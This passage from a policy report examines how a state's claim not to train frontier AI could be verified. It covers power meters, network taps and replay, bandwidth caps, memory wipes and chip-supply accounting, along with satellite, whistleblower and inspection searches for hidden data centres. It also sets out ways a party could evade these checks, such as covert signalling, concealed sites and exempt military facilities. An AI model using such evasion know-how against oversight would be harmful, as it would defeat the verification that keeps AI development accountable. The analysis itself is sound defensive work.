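Electrical power is one candidate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a meter outside the chips and an operator who is trying to conceal training, but its power data come from a mathematical model because real data were not available. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses real measurements, from an Nvidia H200 chip and sensors supplied by Amodo Design, an engineering firm that tests verification hardware. Both papers date from the autumn of 2026, and measuring a single chip is much easier than monitoring a million. A meter would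 probably help most in checking chips declared idle, since a chip that draws almost no power can't be training anything.

### Network taps and replay

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while B keeps the traffic. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and B has to produce the matching traffic.

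In Cankaya's fuller design, B does this inside a sealed area of its own data centre. Computers there reassemble the traffic, repeat the declared computation from its inputs and compare the result with what left the chips. If B can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it has failed. If the traffic matches but the repeated computation gives a different result, the two sides have to investigate.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya thinks it is close to impossible to make a chip that both rivals trust, and notes that nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build jointly trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. He would put three small clusters in the sealed area: one that B trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. All three would receive the same inputs, and no result would leave unless they agreed on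 it. The replay scheme in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) fails if the checking server does not run its code correctly, and the paper also suggests using several servers controlled by independent teams.

Verification might require few extra resources. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. If B reserved 1% of its computing for replay, and replaying a computation took ten times as much computing as the original, the verifier could still repeat one computation in a thousand.

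Replay has to reproduce the original result very precisely, which is hard because AI chips round differently depending on how they group the arithmetic. According to Cankaya, a second machine can reproduce the rounding if B records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how the model was spread over the chips and the number of requests handled together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the extra record is a single whole number. He has demonstrated this with a slow emulator and a model of 4 billion parameters.

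The prototypes reviewed in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* couldn't tell an honest rounding difference from a false result in about 1% of the output. The essay puts the acceptable level below 0.01%. More sampling wouldn't close that gap, because honest outputs would keep failing at the same rate.

Replay alone also cannot fill in the ledger. It shows that the sampled outputs came from the declared model and inputs, but they would still match if the same chips did something else between requests and sent none of it out. For that, the verifier also has to rerun a sample of the declared requests, measure how many chip-hours or how much memory they need, scale this up to all the requests and compare the total with what the fleet could provide. The essay calls this proof of work or proof of memory. It also reveals capacity hidden by slow software, provided the verifier's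 version is fast.

The essay proposes that such a check should explain more than 95% of the computing, because a country might have about 5% of its chips at undeclared sites anyway, and hiding a smaller share at declared sites would add little. That threshold is too low to verify B's claim, because the named run needs only 3.2% and could fit within the unexplained share.

What B reveals depends mostly on the sealed area. The verifier receives hashes and verdicts outside it, but the verifier's cluster inside handles B's weights, code and customers' prompts. Copying a model with a trillion parameters would take about 250 years at a leak of one kilobit per second, so the weights are fairly safe. But an idea for a better algorithm may fit into a few pages, and Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter here. A cluster can also signal one bit each time it deliberately disagrees with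 the others, so he would limit the number of disagreements.

Even with the taps, someone could hide information in users' prompts, which are free text. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* acknowledges that its design doesn't limit this. A device could in principle reword each prompt without changing its meaning, though few customers would want that.

### Limits on bandwidth between racks

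The remaining methods don't reduce the unaccounted hours. They make those hours less useful for training by restricting what the chips can send to each other or keep in memory. If such a restriction slows training by a factor S, the named run is impossible when

(C − V)/S < N.

Without any ledger, V is zero and S would have to be more than 31 in the invented example. If a ledger left only 5% unaccounted for, S would have to be more than 1.6. A mediocre ledger and a mediocre restriction can therefore together rule out a run that neither could rule out alone.

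Bandwidth limits rely on training sending far more data over the network than ordinary use does. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, which can amount to a terabyte for a large model, while a model that answers questions mostly receives and sends text. A data centre usually has a very fast network between its racks (cabinets that hold around a hundred chips each) and a slower one for requests and answers. The verifier would have B disconnect the fast network and cap the slower one.

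How low the cap can be depends on what kind of data B's customers use. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates from Google's published volume of text that a rack takes in about 20 kilobytes per second, and suggests a cap of 100 kilobytes per second. Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology, proposes a cap of 125 megabytes per second for a rack of 72 newer chips in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. That cap is more than a thousand times higher and leaves room for images, but video would strain either one.

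Under a cap of 10 megabytes per second, a rack would need about 28 hours to send one complete update of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, which is far too slow for ordinary training. But researchers at Google and elsewhere have developed low-communication methods, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model and the groups combine their changes only occasionally. In Google's experiments, this reduced the frequency of exchanges by a factor of about 2,000 with little loss of quality. Other researchers have compressed the changes about a hundredfold.

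An informal estimate from 2026 combines the two by applying the compression used for Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, to a trillion-parameter model under the same 10-megabyte cap. Each rack would compute for about five minutes and then spend about 50 minutes sending its changes, so training would slow roughly tenfold. At that speed, B's whole fleet could still finish the named run in about 29 days, but B could not finish it within the 90 days if the ledger left only 5% of the hours unaccounted for. The slowdown could easily be more than tenfold, because Covenant-72B combined only 20 copies and a frontier data centre would need thousands. It could also become smaller as the methods improve.

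Lucid Computing estimates a much larger slowdown, at least 350-fold and more probably 1,000- to 10,000-fold, even though its cap is looser. The slowdown is larger because its design adds two more obstacles. Each rack has only enough memory to run a current frontier model, so the full training state of a model ten times larger would need 36 to 71 racks. A router also sends every request to a random rack, so racks holding different parts of the model could not easily pass their results to the right rack.

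The 350-fold figure applies to a model of 60 trillion parameters, about ten times Lucid's estimate for the current frontier, and to a training run of about 1e27 FLOP. B's named run uses a tenth of that compute and might involve a model small enough to avoid both extra obstacles, so the official in A shouldn't use the figure for it. Lucid accepts that its guarantee is weaker for smaller models and for entirely new training methods. An AI system produced the underlying analysis, whose assumptions generally favour the cheat, but nobody had yet built the design or tried to defeat it. A looser bandwidth cap would weaken the result in proportion, so allowing ten times the bandwidth would lower the minimum to 35-fold.

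Reinforcement learning is a problem for any bandwidth cap, because most of its computing goes into the model's attempts at tasks, which need no more communication than answering customers does. The weight updates need a fast network, but they can run on a small part of the hardware or at a site that isn't in the ledger. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* therefore argues that bandwidth limits alone probably wouldn't slow this kind of training much.

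A cap reveals almost nothing about B's business, since the device only counts bytes, but it makes more work for B's engineers. Lucid would turn each rack into a machine that only answers requests, so web searches, running code, debugging and fine-tuning would have to happen elsewhere. B would also need separate machines with a fast network for its permitted training, and it would still have to keep full records for them.

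### Memory wipes

Chips that can't send much data out might still accumulate the results of hidden training in their own memory. A memory wipe erases them. The verifier has B fill the machine's memory with random data that can't be compressed, then asks for the data at randomly chosen positions. Only a machine that holds the data can answer quickly enough, and if the data fill all the memory, there is no room for anything else. B then reloads an approved model.

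The wipe has to be nearly complete. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calculates that a one-gigabyte model would take up 0.005% of the memory in a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each, so a check that covered 99.9% of the memory would still leave enough room to hide it.

Amodo Design tried this on a rack. Its first test took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. The complete training state of a large current model takes up perhaps 10 to 20 terabytes, so the unwiped storage could have held at least five such states. Most of the delay comes from the solid-state drives, which are much slower than the chips' working memory. If the drives were outside the racks, the wipe might take about 43 minutes, and doing it once a day would use about 3% of B's chip-hours.

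Whether a daily wipe is often enough depends on the bandwidth cap. A wipe is useful if it comes before a rack can receive or pass on a worthwhile amount of training. Under the 10-megabyte cap, an uncompressed trillion-parameter update takes 28 hours to transfer, so a daily wipe would be enough, but compressed updates and smaller models take much less time. The essay proposes a wipe every few minutes, which is impossible with a procedure that takes 43 minutes.

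The verifier must also make sure that the answer comes from the machine it asked. Cankaya estimates that fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, compared with one or two tenths of a microsecond from local memory. This difference should be measurable, but as far as he knows, nobody has demonstrated it between servers. Wipes are among the least intrusive of these methods because they need no access to B's code or weights.

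### The compartmentalisation test

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, by Reuter and colleagues (2026), looks for a property that ordinary use of a model naturally has and frontier training cannot have. Roughly, B must be able to divide everything its machines did into separate jobs, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computation. Every job must start from a model and code that B committed to in advance. Answering a question fits this description, but a training run doesn't, because every step needs the weights that earlier steps produced.

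One of the researchers has informally compared the scale of a request with that of training. A very long request of a million tokens (words or parts of words) is about 2 megabytes. Training on a trillion tokens, a small amount by current standards, takes about a million times as much input and computation. Splitting the training into request-sized steps would not remove the difference, because each step would have to start with the current training state, which is 10 to 20 terabytes, or up to ten million times the size of the request.

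B could show that it meets these limits without revealing its program. It would rerun the sampled jobs on its own machines, and the verifier would compare the sizes and hashes with those from the taps. Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass while carrying out a frontier training run, even with an algorithm designed to defeat the test. If they are right, this is the most attractive of the methods, because it would work for algorithms the verifier has never seen.

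The argument still needs outside scrutiny. The test would depend on taps that capture all the traffic and a rule on how often B may replace the committed model. Without that rule, B could generate attempts for reinforcement learning with one model, commit to an updated model and repeat, with each batch of attempts made up only of small jobs.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Replay would be much easier to interpret if the two sides agreed on a list of permitted models and programs. The verifier would only have to confirm that a sampled output came from something on the list. But B may want to keep its code secret, and its engineers will keep changing it.

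If the verifier can read the program, it still has to decide whether the program trains a model. Rice's theorem, a basic result in computer science, implies that no general method can decide this correctly for every program. In practice the verifier could accept only programs written in a restricted form, or reject some harmless ones. If it can't read the program, it has to rely on outward signs such as the amount of data or computation, and the compartmentalisation test applies in this case.

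Some training looks the same as serving customers. When a model attempts a mathematics problem, it performs the same computation whether a customer asked for the answer or B plans to train on it. Baker and colleagues propose requiring a declared training history for any model in large-scale use, which might help. The verifier could then ask where B's new weights came from, even if it had overlooked the attempts they were trained on.

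Researchers have also tried to recognise training from a chip's behaviour. Hausenloy and Li, whose work Cankaya describes, built an inspector from Anthropic's Claude model that uses power, temperature and similar measurements to judge whether a chip is training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says such classification can work now but predicts that it will become less reliable as training a model and using one grow more alike. It also reports that a proposed type of chip that could prove certain operations did not take place is still at an early design stage.

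The United Nations brief of 2025 gave a more confident assessment, listing the split of computing between training and use among the things that outsiders could verify now or soon. Cankaya doubts that verifying the split would help much. A country might report it correctly and still be training a forbidden model or using a permitted one for a forbidden purpose, so he wants evidence that identifies every computation. That standard is far more demanding than B's claim requires, because a verifier checking a limit on total computing has to find 69 million chip-hours and can ignore what most individual requests were about.

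### How ready the methods are

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, written no later than April 2026, rates how likely it is that each method could be introduced securely with a year's notice. The table lists those ratings alongside the practical work known from 2026.

| Method | Ready within a year? | Practical work |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting the fast network | Yes | Needs no new technology |
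| Bandwidth caps | Yes, down to 100 kilobytes per second | Standard parts; Lucid Computing planned a trial of its full design |
| Taps and replay | Probably | Amodo Design is testing taps; a slow emulator reproduces one small model exactly |
| Proof of work or memory | Probably | No robust demonstration by April |
| Memory wipes | Possibly impractical | One early test by Amodo Design |
| Compartmentalisation test | Not rated | Protocols on paper |

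The essay originally concluded that existing prototypes would hardly slow training, especially reinforcement learning. Any one of three improvements could change this: accounting for more than 95% of the computing, wiping memory every few minutes, or replay that leaves less than 0.01% of the output unexplained. At the time of writing, no prototype known to the author had reached any of these levels. A more hopeful note, added later at the top, predicts prototypes of some of the measures within a few months, most likely proof of memory and replay.

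There is less disagreement between Lucid Computing and the essay than their conclusions suggest. Lucid estimates how hard it would be to train a new model much larger than today's from scratch, whereas the essay is mainly about the risk of further training models that already fit on the racks. An agreement that only banned larger models could soon make good use of bandwidth caps and random routing. B's claim covers every stage of training, so verifying it also requires the accounting that nobody has yet demonstrated robustly.

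All the methods assume that the chips have no connection except the ones the verifier knows about, so a failure of physical security could defeat them. Cankaya would have cameras or guards watch the installation, and would add filters and radio jamming to suppress hidden signals. He thinks keeping these signals below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them.

The slowdown estimates will also become outdated. The essay's guess is that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that work around the stricter measures, if such algorithms exist, but this doesn't apply if AI systems do the research quickly. An official in A who accepts a ledger with 5% unaccounted for because a cap slows training tenfold would have to recalculate whenever somebody publishes a better low-communication method. In B's case, the margin would disappear once the slowdown fell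 below a factor of 1.6.

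## Looking for facilities that were not declared

Suppose B solves all of these problems and produces a ledger that accounts for every chip-hour on its million declared chips. The ledger would look the same if B had another 10,000 H100-equivalents in a building it had never declared. There would be no taps on that building's cables and no records from it for the official in A to sample.

Under the same assumptions, 10,000 chips could perform about 3.1e25 FLOP in 90 days, a little under a third of the named run. They would need about 290 days to complete it, and B would need 32,000 hidden chips to finish in 90 days. A site of 10,000 chips is therefore a bigger problem for a one-year promise than for a 90-day one.

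Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared facilities as a separate task from accounting for known data centres. The verifier has to confirm that there are no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used for violations. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as thousands of AI chips running for several months, so B's 10,000 chips would count.

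*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early survey, lists ten methods and groups them by the access they need. Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence require little or no access from the suspected country. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers require its consent. Location tracking and automatic reporting by chips require agreed rules about hardware. Wasil and colleagues expect every method to miss things, so they recommend combining several so that one may catch what another misses.

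### Why chips are easier to count than buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) would watch both chips and data centres but expect counting chips to be more reliable. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, whereas AI chips come from a narrow supply chain that outsiders could monitor. Chips are also closer to the activity that an agreement would regulate.

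Their remaining reason is distributed training, which may let many small sites work as one large one. If B split its 10,000 hidden chips among 20 buildings, each building would hold 500 chips and draw only 0.75 megawatts. The official would have to find 20 buildings instead of one, and each would be harder to recognise, though the number of missing chips would still be 10,000.

Tracking begins with a count of all the chips at one moment. After that, the verifier only has to keep the counted chips under observation and add new ones to the list as they leave the factory. Inspectors could do the first count by hand and install cameras to confirm that no declared chip leaves its data centre. Scher and Thiergart think states could start immediately if they gave each other access.

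A chip could also report its own location. Servers at known places send it a message and time the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must come from less than 750 kilometres away. That could show a chip had not moved to another continent, but it wouldn't identify the building. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, so Scher and Thiergart say chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

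Both approaches depend on an accurate initial count. A chip that left the supply chain before monitoring began will not be on any list, so cameras and location checks will not reveal that it is missing.

### Reconciling chips made with chips declared

The official can estimate how many chips are missing from the count with a simple sum:

missing = made in B + imported − exported − scrapped − declared.

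Suppose, in the invented example, that foreign sellers' records show 700,000 H100-equivalents delivered to B, and that A's analysts believe B made another 360,000. B exported none and says it scrapped 45,000. That would leave it with 1,015,000, but it declared 1,000,000, so 15,000 are unaccounted for.

The analysts' estimate of B's own production might easily be wrong by 5%, or 18,000 chips. The true number missing could then be anything from zero to 33,000. The accounts would be consistent with complete honesty, with a hidden site of 10,000 chips, and with one large enough to complete the named run in 90 days. Analysts can detect 10,000 missing chips among a million only if the combined error in all the entries stays below about 1% of the fleet.

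Serial numbers would help a great deal. With a list of every chip sold, like the directory in Shavit's scheme, inspectors could ask B about particular chips instead of arguing about totals. The figure of 45,000 scrapped chips is a weak point because it comes only from B, so the official should ask to see scrapped chips before B destroys them.

Records of the real chip trade are much less precise than the invented ones. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the American nonprofit C4ADS, uses trade, government and corporate records to trace restricted Nvidia chips that probably reached Chinese users. Universities bought some of them, others travelled through Southeast Asia, and a $4.6 billion chip importer tied to a complicated group of companies was already under US scrutiny. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so the real quantities could be far higher (Tom's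 Hardware, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*).

Other investigations found much larger flows of chips. The Indian Express's *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips* recounts how The New York Times tracked shipments by Aivres, the US subsidiary of the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes how Huawei used shell companies to buy dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* mentions that a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro was accused of smuggling.

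| What somebody counted | Period | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips named in purchases by Chinese research institutions | July 2025 to January 2026 | 56 chips, $1.7 million | Tom's Hardware, from C4ADS |
| Nvidia chips sent through Southeast Asia and India | 2022 to 2025 | $13.4 million | Tom's Hardware, from C4ADS |
| Aivres's exports to Southeast Asia of computers with Blackwell chips, and related equipment | April 2024 to February 2026 | Over $3 billion | The Indian Express |
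| Servers in the Supermicro accusation | Not given | $2.5 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| Dies that Huawei bought through shell companies | Not given | Over 2 million | IFP |
| Smuggled chips as a share of China's AI computing | Not given | About a third, possibly most | Tom's Hardware, from Epoch AI |

Adding these figures together would be misleading. Aivres's exports may have been legal, since they went to data centres and technology firms outside China, although many of those serve Chinese companies. The Supermicro figure is an allegation. Dies need memory and packaging before they can be used.

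The known routes are large enough that an extra 10,000 chips might not stand out. The 56 chips that C4ADS found in the research institutions' purchases cost about $30,000 each. At that price, 10,000 would cost about $300 million, a tenth of the value of the Blackwell equipment that Aivres shipped.

Many chips that reached China against US rules, however, may be working in ordinary commercial data centres that their owners would be willing to declare. Epoch's estimate of a third is therefore mainly evidence that the sellers' records are unreliable, not that a third of China's computing belongs to a secret programme. Owners would be more likely to declare smuggled chips if A promised not to punish them for how they got the chips, and that might improve the first count more than any new technology.

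Finished models can provide some evidence too. According to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces could show that a developer had used chips missing from the trade records, but only if outsiders can examine the model, which a developer could prevent by keeping it secret.

The count must also include chips outside B's borders. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries were able to buy advanced chips through a gap in US enforcement. Outsiders don't know how many they bought, but purchase orders to Southeast Asia surged over the preceding year. Chinese companies also rented time in data centres there, and few US rules prevented this until Washington tightened its restrictions in November 2026. An inventory of B's territory would miss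 all of this, so A needs records from third countries that may not be parties to the agreement.

### Tracing specialised suppliers

Sellers abroad may know what B buys to make its own chips, even if they can't tell how many it makes. Each H100 carries five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies produce. On that design, 10,000 hidden chips would need 50,000 stacks. If B's chipmakers had bought many more stacks than their reported output required, A would have reason to ask where the rest went.

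A country that buys more parts than its declared chips require may be making unreported chips, or it may just be stockpiling as a precaution. According to IFP, news of planned US controls on high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before they took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. A country with a stockpile can also go on making chips after its recorded purchases stop. Supplier records may eventually reveal a diversion, but perhaps too late to prevent it. The US government learned about Huawei's two million dies only after the purchases.

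Wasil and colleagues suggest inspecting chip factories to establish how many chips they produce. In the example, this could replace the analysts' estimate, which has a 5% error, with an actual count. B would have to let foreigners into some of its most commercially sensitive buildings, and the count would cover only current and future production.

Payments can also point to undeclared facilities. A $300 million purchase is large enough for banks to notice, especially if they must report unusual orders of AI hardware, but shell companies can make the buyer hard to identify. A purchase of a few hundred chips would probably escape both kinds of check.

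### Satellite, thermal and power data

If A can't trace the chips on their way to a hidden site, it can look for the site itself. B's 10,000 chips would draw 15 megawatts, assuming 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment.

The hidden site would be a minor load in an industrial district. Making a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a smelter that produces 100,000 tonnes a year draws about 160 megawatts around the clock. A large electric furnace for melting scrap steel can draw around 100 megawatts while it is running. At about 100 chips per rack, the site's computers might fit on a floor the size of a basketball court, though the cooling and electrical equipment would need more space.

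Commercial satellites can show details smaller than a metre. Wasil and colleagues expect them to identify specialised cooling units and deliveries of computing equipment. A new campus that draws hundreds of megawatts should be hard to miss, because it also needs land, substations and months of construction. But a hall of 100 racks inside an existing building may look ordinary from above, and even a clear picture of the cooling equipment wouldn't show which chips were underneath.

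Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves as heat, which infrared cameras can detect. Wasil and colleagues find infrared imaging particularly promising because heat is hard to mask, but they acknowledge that a camera could miss a site that is underground or releases its heat into a large body of water. Factories also give off heat, so a 15-megawatt hot spot would only give A a reason to ask about the building. Baker and colleagues are less optimistic about images, and class satellite pictures and open-source information as less robust supplements to their main layers of verification.

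Outside observers have located many data centres. Strider, a company that sells strategic intelligence, identified 207 AI data centres owned by Chinese organisations, 106 of them operating (Strider, 2025). The May 2025 count is certainly out of date, because the number of announced and operating sites had more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. It also doesn't show what fraction of all the sites Strider had found.

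Statisticians sometimes estimate an unknown total by comparing two independent lists. If two observers each found 200 sites and 160 were on both lists, the estimate would be 200 × 200 / 160 = 250 sites, of which 10 were on neither list. But the calculation assumes that every site is equally easy to find. A concealed site is likely to be missing from both lists for the same reason, which would make the estimate too low.

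Electricity records could reveal a site that looks unremarkable from above. If A knew how much power reached a building, it could estimate the computation inside. A would have to obtain the records through espionage or place meters on the grid. Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Suppose a region's known industries should use 2,000 megawatts and A's estimate is accurate to 2%. The estimate could be off by 40 megawatts, more than twice what the hidden site needs. Grid records may also omit a data centre inside a power plant.

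### People who know about the site

A whistleblower can report an undeclared facility that nobody has detected from a distance. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three use technology: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. These could help with every part of verification, including finding hidden sites, and would need relatively little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work.

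What matters here is how many people know about the site. Suppose that each of them independently has a 0.1% chance per year of giving A credible information. If 500 people know, the chance that at least one does so within a year is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%.

The chance that at least one person reports the facility is about 86% with 2,000 people and 5% with 50. These figures assume that each person decides independently, which overstates A's chances because the secrecy measures that discourage one employee will discourage the others too. B could also choose people for their loyalty, which Baker and colleagues identify as one of the main uncertainties.

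Wasil and colleagues would offer informants rewards, legal support and secure ways to report. Their precedent is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people shared $83 million after exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds. But those informants reported to an authority in their own country that was legally bound to protect them. An employee in B would be giving a state secret to a rival, and B might block any contact. Wasil and colleagues therefore also suggest regular in-person interviews, which let employees talk without seeking out a foreign official but still depend on the inspector's ability to recognise a lie.

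A's intelligence agencies can use human sources, hacking and intercepted messages without B's permission. They may learn about a small site that satellites would miss, but A might be unable to show the evidence without exposing its source. Third parties would then have to take A's word for it, and B could say that A had invented the accusation.

### Inspecting a suspect site

Inspections are the most sensitive method available, provided that A knows where to send the inspectors and B lets them in. Inspectors inside a building can see the hardware directly instead of inferring its presence from heat or electricity use. A hundred racks are obvious from inside, and even a site of 500 chips would be easy to recognise.

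Remote methods can supply addresses to inspect. If satellite and power data produced a list of 60 buildings that might contain 10,000 chips, and the agreement allowed six inspections a year, a year of inspections that found nothing would clear only a tenth of the list. A good tip from an insider would help more than slightly better satellite images, because it could move the right building to the top of the list.

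The terms of access affect how much a clean result is worth. If B admits inspectors the same day, an empty hall is strong evidence that no data centre was operating there. If B admits them after three weeks of negotiation, the evidence is much weaker, and the inspectors would want to examine the power connections and cooling equipment as well as the hall itself. The agreement should set a deadline for access and specify the consequences of refusal. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could treat refusal as a violation, or presume that it indicates one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Without such a rule, A would learn very little from a refusal, because B could be protecting a legitimate secret.

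### How much could stay hidden

The most specific public estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario and set of recommendations released in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. A supplement on covert projects gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the computing China could have diverted by then, with an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing.

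The estimate assumes that China competently diverts chips, starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out the project's recommended policies. The range is the amount China could acquire without the United States having unambiguous evidence of a violation, though Washington might well be suspicious. If American enforcement were worse or the diversion started earlier, the range would presumably be higher.

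The median is larger than B's whole declared fleet because the project expects the world to have far more computing by the time of the deal. If the median is near the middle of the range in proportional terms, the implied world total is about 400 million H100-equivalents. The project also expects that a hidden programme could not easily add chips after the deal. This is partly why its plan lets declared computing keep growing, which would shrink the hidden share.

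All of this concerns only the diversion of chips, and the project's members are fairly optimistic that someone would find them later. They think even existing kinds of evidence would very likely be enough to detect a hidden programme of that size, though they are less sure of this than of what better technology could do. By 2040 in the scenario, they are very confident that no covert programme exists, because governments have improved lie detectors and ways to verify AI work without exposing secrets.

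The optimism makes sense for 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At the example's 1.5 kilowatts each, they would draw about 2,250 megawatts, 150 times as much as B's hidden site. Newer chips would need less power for the same computation, but a load anywhere near that size would still be much harder to overlook. The same confidence isn't justified for 10,000 chips, which would fall below the project's range if the world had more than 10 million.

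In *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research, Larsen (2026) calls the work on covert projects best-guess modelling and says many team members had different intuitions about it. The interval's upper end is 14 times its lower end, which reflects some of that doubt.

Some commentators think hiding would be easier. They argue that a government could put a data centre in a factory that already draws power for steelmaking, and that a few thousand chips and a few hundred excellent researchers might be enough to reach the frontier. The argument about power is consistent with the comparison above. How many chips it takes to reach the frontier is a question about capability, but a few thousand would be far too few to complete a run the size of B's within 90 days.

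Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a large military complex near Beijing might conceal an AI data centre. He says that he found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and that his review was preliminary and non-specialist. He rightly adds that a government committed to such a programme would try to conceal the evidence. But if the absence of evidence never counts against the idea, satellite pictures can't settle it, and only an inspection or a source inside could.

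Others are more hopeful. In a 2025 Oxford report, Harack and colleagues consider rules for data centres relatively easy to verify, and Scher and Thiergart base their confidence on the narrow supply chain. Much of the disagreement depends on when the chips were made and how many are in one place. Chips that leave a monitored factory after the agreement begins should be easy to follow, and a site of several hundred megawatts should be easy to see. To find 10,000 chips that B bought years earlier, the official would depend heavily on someone revealing them.

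### Sites that a deal exempts

Military and intelligence sites create a different gap, because governments may refuse to admit foreign inspectors to them, and A will probably want the same exemption for its own. The official may then know exactly where one of B's sites is and how much power it draws, but have no right to ask what its chips are doing. Better satellites wouldn't help, and B would break no rule by keeping inspectors out.

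An unlimited exemption could make B's promise almost meaningless. If B kept 32,000 chips at exempt sites, it could complete the named run in 90 days and still truthfully say that no declared machine had carried out the run and that it had no undeclared facilities. Cankaya mentions military exemptions as one factor in how robust an agreement's verification has to be.

Public records give a partial picture of the Chinese military's demand for chips. The New York Times described 3,800 procurement records, about 500 of which showed military units trying to obtain Nvidia hardware, according to Tom's Hardware. The units' work included simulating nuclear explosions, war games and cyberattacks. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an analysis of thousands of procurement documents, concludes that the Chinese military is acquiring advanced American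 chips.

The quantities in these records seem small. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 of Nvidia's Chinese partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that Washington has blacklisted for military ties. The average contract with these or other military-affiliated buyers was worth about $250,000. At $30,000 per chip, a contract of that size spent entirely on chips would buy eight, so buying 10,000 would take about 1,200 contracts. Nvidia similarly says that advanced AI systems usually use at least 100,000 chips and that the military records show only a minuscule number.

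The argument has limits because the records show who won a contract, but not what was delivered. Some buyers' names are also missing from the official data, which generally means the buyer is a sensitive state body. A government building a secret cluster would have little reason to seek chips through public tenders.

It may also be hard to tell which sites are military. Strider found 856 organisations involved in China's AI data centres, 88 of which had at least one documented tie to the military, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. If an exemption covered any data centre with military users, B could extend it to large commercial sites. The agreement should instead list the exempt sites by address and cap their total number of chips.

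Inspectors could enforce such a maximum from outside the sites, by counting the chips that enter and leave and metering the electricity. They would learn nothing about the work inside, but A would know the most computation it could involve. If B's exempt sites held 5,000 H100-equivalents, they could perform at most about 1.6e25 FLOP in 90 days at the example's training speed.

The official then has to add this amount to the computing that the ledger could have missed. After 3,000 clean checks, B's improved ledger could still have missed about 2.6% of the declared fleet's work, equivalent to 26,000 chips. Another 5,000 at exempt sites brings the total to 31,000, just short of the 32,000 that the named run needs. A hidden site of 10,000 chips would raise the total to 41,000, more than enough for the run if B could combine all of this computing.

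## What arms control learned about undeclared sites

Nobody has yet searched for hidden data centres under an international agreement, so there is no record of how well such searches work. Nuclear and biological arms control have a record of about fifty years, during which inspectors and intelligence agencies missed several large programmes. In 2003 the United States and its allies also invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq no longer had.

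### What nuclear inspectors certify

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites. A country without nuclear weapons that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material. It declares its uranium and plutonium and the facilities that hold them. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. The IAEA publishes its conclusions once a year.

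The more modest of the International Atomic Energy Agency's two main findings is that a country's *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. To reach it, inspectors need accounts that balance and access to the declared sites. A country with a secret plant could still receive this finding, because it concerns only whether the country's declaration is correct.

The stronger finding, which the IAEA calls the broader conclusion, is that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. According to a table from the JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, both findings require that inspectors saw no sign that declared material was diverted. The broader conclusion also requires that they finished evaluating the country as a whole and saw no sign of undeclared material or activities.

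That evaluation depends on the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that a country may choose to sign. A country that signs must report on activities such as uranium mining, nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. It must also let inspectors make short-notice visits to places with no declared material and take samples there. Analysts compare the results with satellite images, trade data and information from other governments. They can still report only that they have seen no indication of a hidden programme, which is weaker than saying that none exists.

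In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verification visits at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to a summary of its latest safeguards statement by the news site El Balad. Of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, 182 had comprehensive agreements:

| Situation | States | Finding for 2025 |
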